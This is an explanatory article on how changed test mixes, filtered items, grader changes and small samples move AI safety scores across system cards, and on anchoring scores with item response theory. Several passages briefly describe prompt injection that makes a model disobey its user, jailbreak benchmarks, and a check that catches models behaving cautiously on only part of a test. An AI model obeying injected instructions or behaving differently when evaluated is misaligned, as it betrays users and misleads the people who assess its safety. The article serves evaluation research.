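# How changed test sets, filtered items and small samples alter AI safety scores between model releases

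## How a safety score is calculated and what can change between releases

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports how the model did on the developer's safety and capability tests. Most of the safety results are given as the percentage of test cases in which the model behaved acceptably. Readers compare that percentage with the one in the previous card, which can mislead them because the score can fall even when the new model is safer in every category of the test.

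Suppose the test has two categories of harmful request. Category A has easy cases, such as blunt requests for help with a crime, and category B has hard ones, such as the same requests framed as fiction. Between the two releases, the developer decides the test has too many easy cases and lowers their share.

| | Share of old test | Share of new test | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
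| Category A | 80% | 50% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Category B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 84% |
| Published score | | | 95.2% | 91.75% |

The new model beats the old one in both rows, and its published score is 3.45 points lower.

### From one item to a headline score

System cards are long. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) runs past 190 pages. OpenAI's shorter card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers requests for disallowed content, separate tests for users under 18, image inputs, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), health questions, factual errors, and whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving its users.

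Developers calculate nearly every number in such a document the same way. The developer assembles an evaluation set made up of items, each of which is one test case (a prompt, a conversation or a simulated task). The model responds to each item. A grader, often another language model working from a written policy or rubric, marks each response as acceptable or not, and the developer averages the marks. The main metric in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is "not_unsafe", which records whether the output breaks the relevant OpenAI policy. The card gives one figure per category, from 0.703 for gore to 0.957 for nonviolent illicit behaviour. Anthropic gives a headline score (a single figure for a whole test) for its single-turn harmful requests. Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of prompts across 16 policy areas and seven languages.

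A safety score depends on what counts as one case. In long simulated conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the assistant's *messages* that comply with policy, while Anthropic reports the share of *conversations* in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. If a model gets 99% of its messages right and its failures are scattered at random, it will complete about 90% of ten-message conversations without a failure (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904), so the same behaviour could be reported as 99% or 90%.

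When a test has several categories, the average over all items works out as

score = sum over categories of (category's share of the test × pass rate in that category)

The old model scores 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 80 = 95.2 on the old test, and the new model scores 0.5 × 99.5 + 0.5 × 84 = 91.75 on the new test. For a given set of items and a given grader, the pass rates depend on the model, but whoever built the test chose the shares.

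To separate the two, ask what the old model would have scored on the new test: 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 80 = 89.5. Going from 95.2 to 89.5 involves no change of model at all. This is the mix effect, and it comes to −5.7 points. Going from 89.5 to 91.75 involves no change of test, and this true improvement comes to +2.25 points. Together they make the published fall of 3.45. (The 89.5 is also what a developer gets by actually testing the old model again on the new set, a re-run baseline.)

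The split depends slightly on which change is made first. The new model scores 96.4 on the *old* test, which makes the improvement +1.2 and the mix effect −4.65. The improvement looks smaller in this order because the old test gave little weight to category B, where most of the gain was. Both splits are valid. Any single figure for how much safer the new model is depends on how much each category should count, which is a judgment made separately from the calculation.

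### What can change between two cards

Between releases, a developer may change not only the category shares but also the items, the grader or the policy behind it, the model snapshot, and which runs to count. Any of these changes can move a published figure.

Developers change test items for ordinary reasons. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with how people try to misuse models, and for Opus 5 it added a new set of adversarial cases on elections. The Opus 5 card notes under several tables that older models' results differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates".

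Merging, splitting or resizing a category changes the shares. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two overlapped. The merged figure is a weighted average over both kinds of item, so it can be higher or lower than the old "hate" figure even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The same card renames "violence" to "gore", which changes only the label.

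A change in the scoring rule can eliminate a gap between two models' scores. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI began subtracting points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. Before the adjustment, the older GPT-5.1 Instant scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant (50.8 against 47.9). After it, both score 49.6. The adjustment may well be fairer, since padding an answer doesn't make it safer, but an unadjusted score from one card can't be compared directly with an adjusted score from another.

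A score also depends on which version of the model the developer tested. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and keep updating it after release, so one product name can cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) compares three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant on the same gore evaluation. The version without an update label scores 0.604, the May update 0.797 and the June update 0.827. Test settings also affect scores. Opus 5's 96.34% was measured without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before every conversation) and pools runs with and without extended "thinking". In Anthropic's consumer app, with a system prompt and thinking always on, the rate is 98.54%. This 2.2-point difference is about twice the largest gap between any two of the five Claude models that Anthropic compares without a system prompt.

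Finally, someone must decide which runs to count. The clearest small examples come from capability tests. After releasing the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached by an unintended route on BrowseComp, a web-search test. It marked them as incorrect, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Exclusions can also mean that two models are scored on different numbers of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a comparison in which one model was scored on all 122 tasks and its rival on 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over.

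In practice several of these changes arrive together, and an outsider can rarely pull them apart. OpenAI's cards of May and August 2026 both give results for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, under the same test names:

| Test | Model | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Hate | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm, image input | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.993 | 0.871 |
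| Self-harm, image input | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.982 | 0.868 |

In May the older model led by almost eight points on hate, and in August the two models tied at a perfect score. On self-harm with images, both models' scores dropped by 11 or 12 points. OpenAI warns in the August card that readers should generally not compare its figures with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders, datasets and other details evolve. It also says that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, so the models may have changed too. But a change in the test or the grader seems the more likely cause when two different models' scores shift by nearly the same amount in the same direction.

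### What the score is supposed to be about

The few hundred prompts in a test represent a wider range of situations, called the evaluation population. A score is informative only about the population its prompts come from, which may not be ordinary use. OpenAI built its main disallowed-content tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it says the error rates are not representative of average traffic. So a score of 0.934 on violent illicit behaviour does not mean that 6.6% of such conversations with the model go wrong, let alone 6.6% of all conversations.

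The score formula can also give a behaviour's prevalence, which is the rate at which it occurs in actual use, provided that the category shares come from real traffic and the items in each category resemble what users send. Suppose 99.9% of harmful requests in real use are of the easy kind, category A, and 0.1% are of the hard kind. The old model then fails on about 1.02% of harmful requests and the new model on about 0.52%. Users would therefore meet about half as many failures with the new model, even though its safety score was 3.45 points lower.

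Some developers use a conversion factor to estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use from its result on a hard test. OpenAI's test for gender bias uses more than 600 prompts, chosen because they drew a high rate of biased answers from an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini. The company describes these prompts as an order of magnitude more difficult than standard traffic and divides the result by ten before publishing it, which gives 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Dividing every model's result by ten assumes that the ratio between results on hard prompts and results on ordinary ones is the same for every model. That could be roughly true, but a model trained specifically on the hard prompts would be an exception.

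### How much of a score is luck

Even if nothing about the test changes, a score moves a little depending on which items happened to get into it. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average over that whole population, and the published score is an estimate of it. For a pass rate p on n independent items, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the miss, is

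standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score give the usual 95% margin. At a pass rate of 90%, a set of 50 items has a margin of about 8 points, and a set of 1,000 items has a margin of about 2. The square root makes precision expensive: to halve the margin a developer needs four times as many items.

In the example at the start, if the old test had 1,000 items, 200 of them were in category B, and the old model's 80% score there has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The new model gained 4 points in that category, so with tests of that size, the "true improvement" might be partly luck.

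The precision of scores in published cards varies widely. Anthropic reports a margin of ±0.16 points for Opus 5's overall rate on harmless responses, but in long conversations about suicide and self-harm it reports 69% ± 9 for Opus 5 and 58% ± 14 for Claude Fable 5. If the ±14 is a 95% margin on independent conversations, it corresponds to fewer than 50 of them. OpenAI's August figures for extremism also allow a guess at the sample size. The six models score 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which are 50, 49 and 48 out of 53 to three decimal places. The test set may therefore contain 53 items or a multiple of 53. If it contains 53, a single response changes the score by almost two points. Miller recommends that developers report the number of questions and the standard error with each score, which would make these guesses unnecessary.

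The simple formula can also make a score look more certain than it is, because it assumes independent items and test sets often contain related ones, such as one scenario in several wordings or one prompt run many times. Fifty variations on five scenarios provide less information than fifty separate scenarios. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors that allow for this clustering can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. The margin also covers only random error in drawing items from whatever population the developer sampled. In the two-category example, a million items would shrink the margin almost to zero but leave the mix effect at −5.7.

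### Three views on how to keep a test

People who build and read these tests disagree about what should stay fixed. Some would replace old items with harder ones when recent models all score near the maximum (saturation). OpenAI took this view in its GPT-5 card, where it wrote that its standard set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental change. Others would keep the items, so that any change in the score has to come from the model and readers can follow one measure over years. A third approach is to sample real use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with the previous model, had the new model write a new final reply, and estimated how often the result would be disallowed content.

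## The case for replacing saturated tests with harder cases

A developer mainly wants a safety test to find failures to fix in the next round of training and to show whether a new model has become worse at something. A test that every recent model passes is little help with either, because the training team has no bad answers to study and two models that behave very differently on difficult requests get the same score. People who favour replacement conclude that the developer should bring in items that current models still get wrong, and do so again when the models catch up.

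### What a score of 99.5% hides

A model that passes 99.5% of a 1,000-item test fails only five items, and those five are all the developer learns about the model's weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the highest plausible rate is about seven times the lowest.

Suppose the next model is twice as likely to fail, and fails ten items. The published score drops from 99.5% to 99.0%. But if two equally safe models had 15 failures between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 5 and 10 about 30% of the time, so the developer can't tell whether the new model is less safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 4,700 items per model. If the two models failed 30% and 60% of a harder test, about 40 items per model would be enough.

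Easier tests are worse at telling models apart, even though their scores have smaller margins of error, because the gaps between models shrink faster than the margins do. On 1,000 items, a score of 99.5% has a margin of about 0.4 points, and a score of 70% has a margin of about 2.8. If every model's failure rate falls by a factor of 100, the gaps also shrink by a factor of 100, but the margins shrink only by a factor of about 10.

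Grading mistakes also matter more near the ceiling. A grader that wrongly fails one good response in 200 will produce about five false failures per 1,000, which could account for the whole gap between a score of 99.5% and 100%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the company checked by hand the failures on a test of self-harm requests with images and found that the grader had marked some acceptable responses as unsafe.

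### From the Standard set to the Production Benchmarks

In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported results on two sets of harmful requests. On the Standard Refusal Evaluation, GPT-4o and three versions of o1, the company's first reasoning models, all scored between 0.99 and 1. OpenAI had also written a harder set, the Challenging Refusal Evaluation, to measure further progress. On that set, GPT-4o scored 0.713 and the o1 models scored between 0.92 and 0.934. GPT-4o failed more than three times as many of the harder requests as any of the o1 models, a difference in safety that the Standard scores did not show.

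By April 2025 the Challenging set separated the newest models less well. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gave overall scores of 0.92 for o3, 0.90 for o4-mini and 0.92 for o1. The set was not quite saturated, though. The models still failed about 8 to 10% of requests, they may simply have been about equally safe, and some categories did separate them. On instructions for self-harm, for example, o1 scored 0.85 and both newer models scored 1. The Standard set had much less room left for improvement. The lowest safety score for o4-mini on that set was 0.93, for extremist propaganda, and OpenAI noted that the category had only 30 prompts and the model had failed two.

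In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI (2025) used prompts from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, partly because models had not yet saturated those tests. On one set, GPT-4.5 passed 51% and GPT-4o passed 50%. The reasoning model o3-mini passed only 26%, which OpenAI said was not unexpected because the set had been generated against o3-mini alone. A set built from one model's failures finds weaknesses quickly, but it is hardest on that model and may therefore make its successors look safer than they are.

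The main replacement came in July 2025, with OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*. ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse websites and run commands for a user, scored a perfect 1.000 in six of the eight Standard categories. OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing that set and introduced the Production Benchmarks to replace it. The new set consists of mostly multi-turn conversations in several languages. ChatGPT agent scored between 0.803 and 0.989 on it and beat o3 in all 11 categories, by less than 0.01 for personal data and by 0.145 for threatening hate speech.

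Because OpenAI tested o3 in both April and July, its scores on all three sets are available:

| Category (o3) | Standard | Challenging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.672 |
| Threatening hate speech | 1 | 0.82 | 0.746 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1 | 0.91 | 0.779 |
| Nonviolent illicit requests | 1 | 0.91 | 0.739 |
| Violent illicit requests | 1 | 0.96 | 0.838 |
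| Instructions for self-harm | 1 | 1 | 0.894 |

Someone who had only the first and last columns might think that o3 had become much less safe between April and July. OpenAI may have updated the model or the grader in those three months, so the table can't entirely rule that out. A cleaner comparison comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download. OpenAI gave scores for four models on both sets in that one document. Three categories match closely enough to compare:

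| Category | Set | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit requests | Standard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Production | 0.633 | 0.845 | 0.817 | 0.744 |
| Nonviolent illicit requests | Standard | 0.983 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| | Production | 0.573 | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.656 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Standard | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
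| | Production | 0.939 | 0.862 | 0.967 | 0.866 |

GPT-4o scores almost 37 points lower on violent requests in the newer set than in the Standard set. Both scores describe the same model, so the drop reflects the change in questions. The Standard items are relatively straightforward. The newer conversations are long, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the company typically includes bad answers from earlier models in its offline test conversations. The model being tested therefore has to depart from answers that appear to be its own, which is harder than refusing a blunt request at the start.

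The table is also the best evidence for replacement. All four models have perfect Standard scores on violent requests, but their Production scores span 21 points. Newer models don't always score higher on the harder Production set. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-4o leads o4-mini by almost eight points there, compared with one point on the Standard set.

Two days later OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported both sets. On the Standard set, OpenAI commented on only two small differences, both on personal data, and attributed neither to a real change in the model. On the Production Benchmarks, it compared gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, with GPT-4o and found statistically significant changes in four categories. The new model did better on violent and nonviolent illicit requests but worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Researchers who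 read the sexual outputs judged the violations to be of low severity. OpenAI said it would target the two worse categories in later work.

### The harder sets begin to saturate

The next cards contain an example of this guidance. OpenAI had added tests on mental health and on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that both GPT-5.1 models had slipped slightly on emotional reliance and said it was investigating. A month later, it reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.955 on that test, up from 0.785 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The mental health score rose from 0.684 to 0.915. OpenAI could hardly have seen the decline or the improvement on a test where both models scored 0.99.

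But gains this fast saturate the new test as well. By March 2026, three successive models had perfect scores on extremism in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). On nonviolent illicit requests, the same models scored 0.837, 0.923 and 1.000. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 0.790 on harassment, so a test set can saturate in one category and remain useful in another.

By then, OpenAI had built "dynamic" tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these, a simulated user continues the conversation and adapts to the model's replies instead of following a fixed dialogue. OpenAI introduced them partly because earlier tests had saturated. On the mental health test, GPT-5.1 Thinking got 75.3% of its messages right, GPT-5.2 Thinking 97.5% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 98.5%, which left little room for improvement.

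OpenAI's jailbreak test, based on the academic benchmark StrongReject, went through a similar cycle. The benchmark combines known jailbreaks with harmful requests. In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking scored at least 0.995 in all four categories. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. For GPT-5.4, it replaced the benchmark with multi-turn attacks drawn from red-teaming exercises.

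Removing easy items and writing hard ones both lower the score, but only new items can uncover new failures. Suppose two models fail 20 and 30 items on a test of 1,000, and the developer removes 800 items that both passed. Their scores fall from 98% and 97% to 90% and 85%. The gap is five times as wide, but it comes from the same 20 and 30 failures. Filtering saves money and makes a difference easier to notice. On the filtered StrongReject set, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 against 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant, and OpenAI traced the drop partly to grader errors and partly to a real regression on illicit requests. However, if a later model starts failing the deleted items, nobody will see it.

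The case for replacement is weakened by the fact that saturated tests can still detect some regressions. A test at its ceiling can't show improvement, but a score of 100% can still fall. After the three perfect scores on extremism, GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, according to OpenAI. If the category is small, that drop could come from only a few failures, which would be weak evidence of a regression but still some evidence. A saturated test can also catch a large regression on easy requests, which would be worth knowing about because the requests are easy.

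Saturation is a good reason to add harder items but a much weaker reason to drop the old ones. OpenAI ran both sets in the summer of 2025 and could have continued to do so. The best argument for dropping the easy test is that perfect scores mislead readers. GPT-4o's 1.000 on violent requests makes the model look safe, yet it failed more than a third of the hard conversations. But that is at least as good a reason to publish the two scores together, or to keep the easy test internally to catch regressions, as it is to retire the easy test.

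In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to make it disobey its user. OpenAI reported that scores on attacks placed in simulated email connectors rose from 0.575 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.997 for GPT-5.2 Instant, and it described its prompt-injection tests as essentially saturated. The company had taken the test items from the same body of data that it used for training, and it warned that the results don't show how well a model would resist new attacks. A near-perfect score may show only that the model has learned a particular collection of attacks. Harder items from the same collection wouldn't remove that doubt, so the replacements have to come from a different source.

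### A public test that writes its own replacements

OpenAI's hard sets are private, and the company decides when to renew them. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), Naphade tries to renew a test set publicly and largely automatically. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, sorted the risks named in government and company policies into 314 narrow categories and tested models on each. Naphade argues that a fixed benchmark ages because governments regulate new risks that it doesn't cover and models learn to refuse its prompts.

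The updating process begins with a program that searches 16 sources of legislation and AI policy, including the US Congress's website and China's internet regulator. Language models pick out clauses that describe a testable harm, split them into separate risks, and match each risk to an existing category or propose a new one. People review the clauses and the proposed changes. The first run added 21 categories, based on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions. More than half of the clauses came from the United States. The new categories include theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), autonomous cyberattacks, and fake media intended to influence elections.

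For every category, old or new, a language model then writes eight candidate prompts, each in the voice of a randomly chosen persona so that the wording varies. A second model criticises each prompt and a third rewrites it. Five are kept, either chosen by a human reviewer or taken in order. The system writes a second version of each that opens with an appeal to authority, then translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Naphade tested 14 models on two prompts per category in four languages, which makes 2,680 items, many of them translations of one another. A grader gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

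All but two models scored between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 because their providers' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those two scores measure the filters and don't show how either model would have answered. Harder prompts would not fix this if the filters still blocked them all. The test also included no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked nearly all requests on these subjects would have scored just as well.

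Naphade also ran the 2024 prompts with the same grader, so the old and new sets can be compared. On English prompts, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new set. But the old set wasn't saturated. Excluding the two blocked models, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 on the old set and from 0.20 to 0.91 on the new one. The update mainly affected particular models. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from second place among the 12 unblocked models to seventh, while Llama 3.3 70B rose slightly. Because the old prompts still produced a wide spread of scores, the strongest reason for this update is its coverage of new risks.

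Automatic renewal also leaves some of the developer's choices to other models. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the prompts and graded the answers, and Naphade acknowledges that relying on a single grader may have introduced bias. If newer models write and grade a later edition, the test's difficulty and the strictness of its grading could both change.

### What the supporters of harder tests concede

OpenAI's own descriptions limit what readers can conclude from its hard test sets. In July 2025 OpenAI described the Production Benchmarks as conversations "representative of production data", but by November it had changed this to "representative of challenging examples from production data". The change matters because the two kinds of sample give very different error rates. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 19% of the challenging harassment items. On a sample meant to resemble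 ordinary traffic, the estimated failure rate for the same model and category was about 0.056%, roughly 340 times lower.

A harder test doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, just as a crash test doesn't estimate how often cars crash. Supporters of replacement can accept this limit without giving up much, since they want the test for finding weaknesses and comparing models. But a developer who publishes only scores from the hard set leaves readers with no idea how often the failures happen.

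The other drawback of replacing a test is that old and new scores can't be compared directly. Nobody can convert a Standard score into a Production score, because the drop differs from model to model. On violent requests, it was 37 points for GPT-4o and under 16 for o4-mini. Even within the Production Benchmarks, scores for the same model have varied from card to card. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.923 on hate in its own card, 0.979 in the GPT-5.4 card and 0.927 in the GPT-5.5 card. An updated model, a changed test or chance could be responsible. The 5.6-point rise between the first two cards is larger than the 3.6 points by which GPT-5.4 Thinking trailed GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same category in March.

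## The case for keeping the same test items across releases

When two models answer the same items, with the same grader and settings, a difference between their scores can come only from the models or from chance. If the items change, the test may also account for part of the difference, which is one reason GPT-5.2 Thinking's 5.6-point rise in the hate category is hard to interpret.

Shared items also reduce the effect of chance in item selection. A set that happens to contain many hard items lowers both models' scores, so much of the effect cancels out in the comparison. Keeping the same items across releases also lets readers compare models several releases apart. If one card compares model A with model B, and the next compares B with C on new items, the two cards together don't give the difference between A and C.

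The practical proposal is to replace part of the test at a time and use the remaining items to link scores between versions. Hardly anyone would keep every item forever, because a saturated test provides little information.

### How exam boards change the questions

An exam board can't set the same exam every year, because pupils would share the questions with the next year's pupils. But if it writes a new exam and the average mark falls, it can't tell whether the pupils were weaker or the questions harder. Many boards therefore carry over some questions, called anchor items, and use the results on them to put scores from both exams on one scale, a step called linking.

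Suppose last year's pupils got 70% on the anchors and 68% on the other questions. This year's pupils also get 70% on the anchors but only 62% on the new questions. Since both groups did equally well on the shared questions, the new ones are probably about six points harder, and the board can adjust the marks. If this year's pupils had also done worse on the anchors, the board would have attributed at least part of the fall to the pupils.

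*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that two versions of a test can also be linked by having some test-takers take both. This is rarely practical with pupils but easy with AI models, as long as the older model is still available. If the two versions share anchor items, the developer needs only the older model's recorded answers.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Percentages are awkward for linking because the same improvement adds a different number of points on easy and hard items. Test designers get around this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers and items on a common scale. The version that both of the safety studies below use has two parameters for each item:

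P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

P(pass) is the probability that a grader marks the model's response to the item as acceptable. A model's ability is a number that, in a safety test, represents its tendency to respond safely. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability increases past the difficulty. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

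Take an older model with an ability of 3.0, a newer one with an ability of 3.5, and items that all have a = 1:

| | Ability | Passes items of difficulty 0 | Passes items of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 3.0 | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Newer model | 3.5 | 97.1% | 81.8% |
| Gain | 0.5 | 1.8 points | 8.7 points |

The same gain in ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.65 on both sets, but it adds 1.8 points to the score on the easy set and 8.7 on the hard one. If the developer switched from the easy set to the hard one between releases, readers would compare the older model's 95.3% with the newer model's 81.8% and see a 13.5-point drop.

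Anchors prevent this mistake. Suppose the new test combines some of the old items, which have a difficulty of 0, with new items of unknown difficulty. The newer model passes 97.1% of the old items, so its ability is 3.5. It passes 81.8% of the new items, which means its ability exceeds their difficulty by 1.5, so their difficulty is 2. The formula then predicts that the older model would pass 73.1% of the new items, even though it was never tested on them.

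Model abilities can't be compared across releases without anchors, the test items that both releases share. Adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from results on new items alone whether a better model faced harder items or a worse model faced easier ones.

The scale can also drift if the developer re-estimates everything for each release. In an experiment reported in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), one examinee's estimated ability moved by 69% of the spread of scores when the surrounding population changed, even though the items stayed the same. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues avoid re-estimating old items in a growing collection of language-model benchmarks by estimating the first anchors from a group of reference models, then holding those values fixed as they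 add each new dataset.

Easy anchors measure a strong model poorly. With 50 anchors of difficulty 0, the newer model would pass 48 or 49. Those results correspond to abilities of about 3.2 and 3.9, so a single response changes the estimate by more than the difference between the two models. At an ability of 3.0, an item of difficulty 2 provides more than four times as much information as an item of difficulty 0. A developer who wants a usable link therefore has to carry over hard items while models still fail some of them, because most items on a saturated test are too easy to be good anchors.

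### What two studies of safety tests found

Two studies published in 2026 apply the two-parameter model to safety benchmarks. Both show whether the formula fits safety data and how few items a developer would need to keep, but neither follows a developer's test through successive releases.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed six public benchmarks of 100 to 11,435 items, with results from 29 to 82 models on each. They marked every response as safe or unsafe and fitted an item response formula to each benchmark separately. The estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 (1 means an identical order).

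On one benchmark, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that two models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability.

This result is less dramatic than it looks, because the ordinary scores already differ clearly, at 43 failures and one failure on 1,000 items. The ability scale spreads out scores near the top of the range, but it also magnifies the noise there. For example, going from one failure to two lowers the log-odds of passing (the scale on which ability is measured when a = 1) by about 0.7. The method does use some extra information, because it gives more weight to failures on items that separate models well, but a developer would still need harder items to measure the safest models precisely.

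The study mainly aimed to make testing cheaper. It extended an adaptive method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which picks the most informative next item given the model's answers so far. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items chosen this way ranked ten held-out models with a correlation of 0.91 to the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. But random items did as well on HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the adaptive method hadn't reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached it with about 556.

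Adaptive testing gives each model different items, so it relies entirely on the common scale to compare models. A fixed subset is simpler for comparing releases. The best fixed subsets built with item response theory cut the number of items by 80% to 99.8%, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. These figures exclude SafetyBench and HarmBench; on HarmBench, choosing items at random worked equally well.

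In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. Two of the four researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, health questions and truthfulness. The researchers used three quarters of the models to choose items for shorter tests, then checked those tests on the remaining models.

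On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items, and reduced the testing needed by 97 to 99%. The researchers also built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each kind of safety behaviour they had identified. Together they use under 2% of all the items. Each had a lower error than a random set of the same size, though on one the difference was tiny (0.065 against 0.067). Careful selection helped less in longer tests, and by 50 items random choice matched or beat the adaptive method on five of the eight benchmarks.

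Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or that the same items will stay informative for future models. The second limit is a serious problem for comparing releases with the same items, because those items have to work on models that don't exist yet.

The short tests are also too coarse for many comparisons between releases. One response in a 25-item test is worth four points, and the three fixed tests had typical errors of roughly four to six points, assuming a scale from 0 to 1. Tests with errors that large can roughly rank 192 very different models, but successive releases often differ by a point or two. Both studies also discarded items on which virtually all models agreed, so the short tests would miss new failures on those items, as OpenAI's filtered jailbreak test would.

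Even so, the results make cost a weaker excuse for dropping an old test. If a few dozen items preserve much of its ranking information, a developer can afford to run a few hundred old items alongside each new set.

### When anchors leak or go out of date

A published item can end up in a later model's training data, and the model may then pass it without having become safer in general. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, examined 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models and describe this as one reason that benchmarks lose room to show improvement. They studied mostly capability tests, but the same process can affect safety tests.

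Leakage does more damage in anchors than in ordinary items, because linking spreads the error to the rest of the test. For example, the newer of the two models above might have a true ability of 3.0, the same as the older one, but pass 97.1% of the anchors instead of 95.3% because it saw some of them in training. The developer would then estimate its ability at 3.5. Since it passes 73.1% of the new items, the developer would estimate their difficulty at 2.5 instead of 2, and predict that the older model would have passed only 62.2% of them. The 1.8-point gain on the anchors would therefore produce a false improvement of almost 11 points on the new items.

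Keeping the anchors private makes a leak into training data less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a company may draw its test items and its training data from the same source, as OpenAI did for some of its prompt-injection tests. The pattern of answers can help reveal a leak. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones fits the formula badly, which in human exams can be a sign of cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this check to find models that had been told to act with special caution on only part of a test. It caught at least 90% of such runs, while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine models. When the models behaved cautiously throughout the test, it caught only 35%. They didn't try the check on leaked items, but a leak that covered all the anchors would probably be as hard to spot as caution throughout the test, since it would look like higher ability.

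Items can also become outdated without leaking. A developer may change its policy so that a response that once passed now fails. If it has kept the older model's responses, it can regrade them under the new policy to keep scores comparable across releases. New kinds of risk are harder to handle because no old items test for them. None of the 2024 prompts could serve as anchors for the 21 categories that *AIR-BENCH Live* added, so any series for those categories has to start with the new edition.

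### Do the anchors work the same way for every model?

Linking assumes that an anchor item is equally difficult for old and new models of equal ability. Psychometricians call a violation of this assumption differential item functioning. It could easily arise in safety tests. If a company trains a new model heavily against one type of jailbreak, items of that type become easier for that model, while other items stay about as difficult as before.

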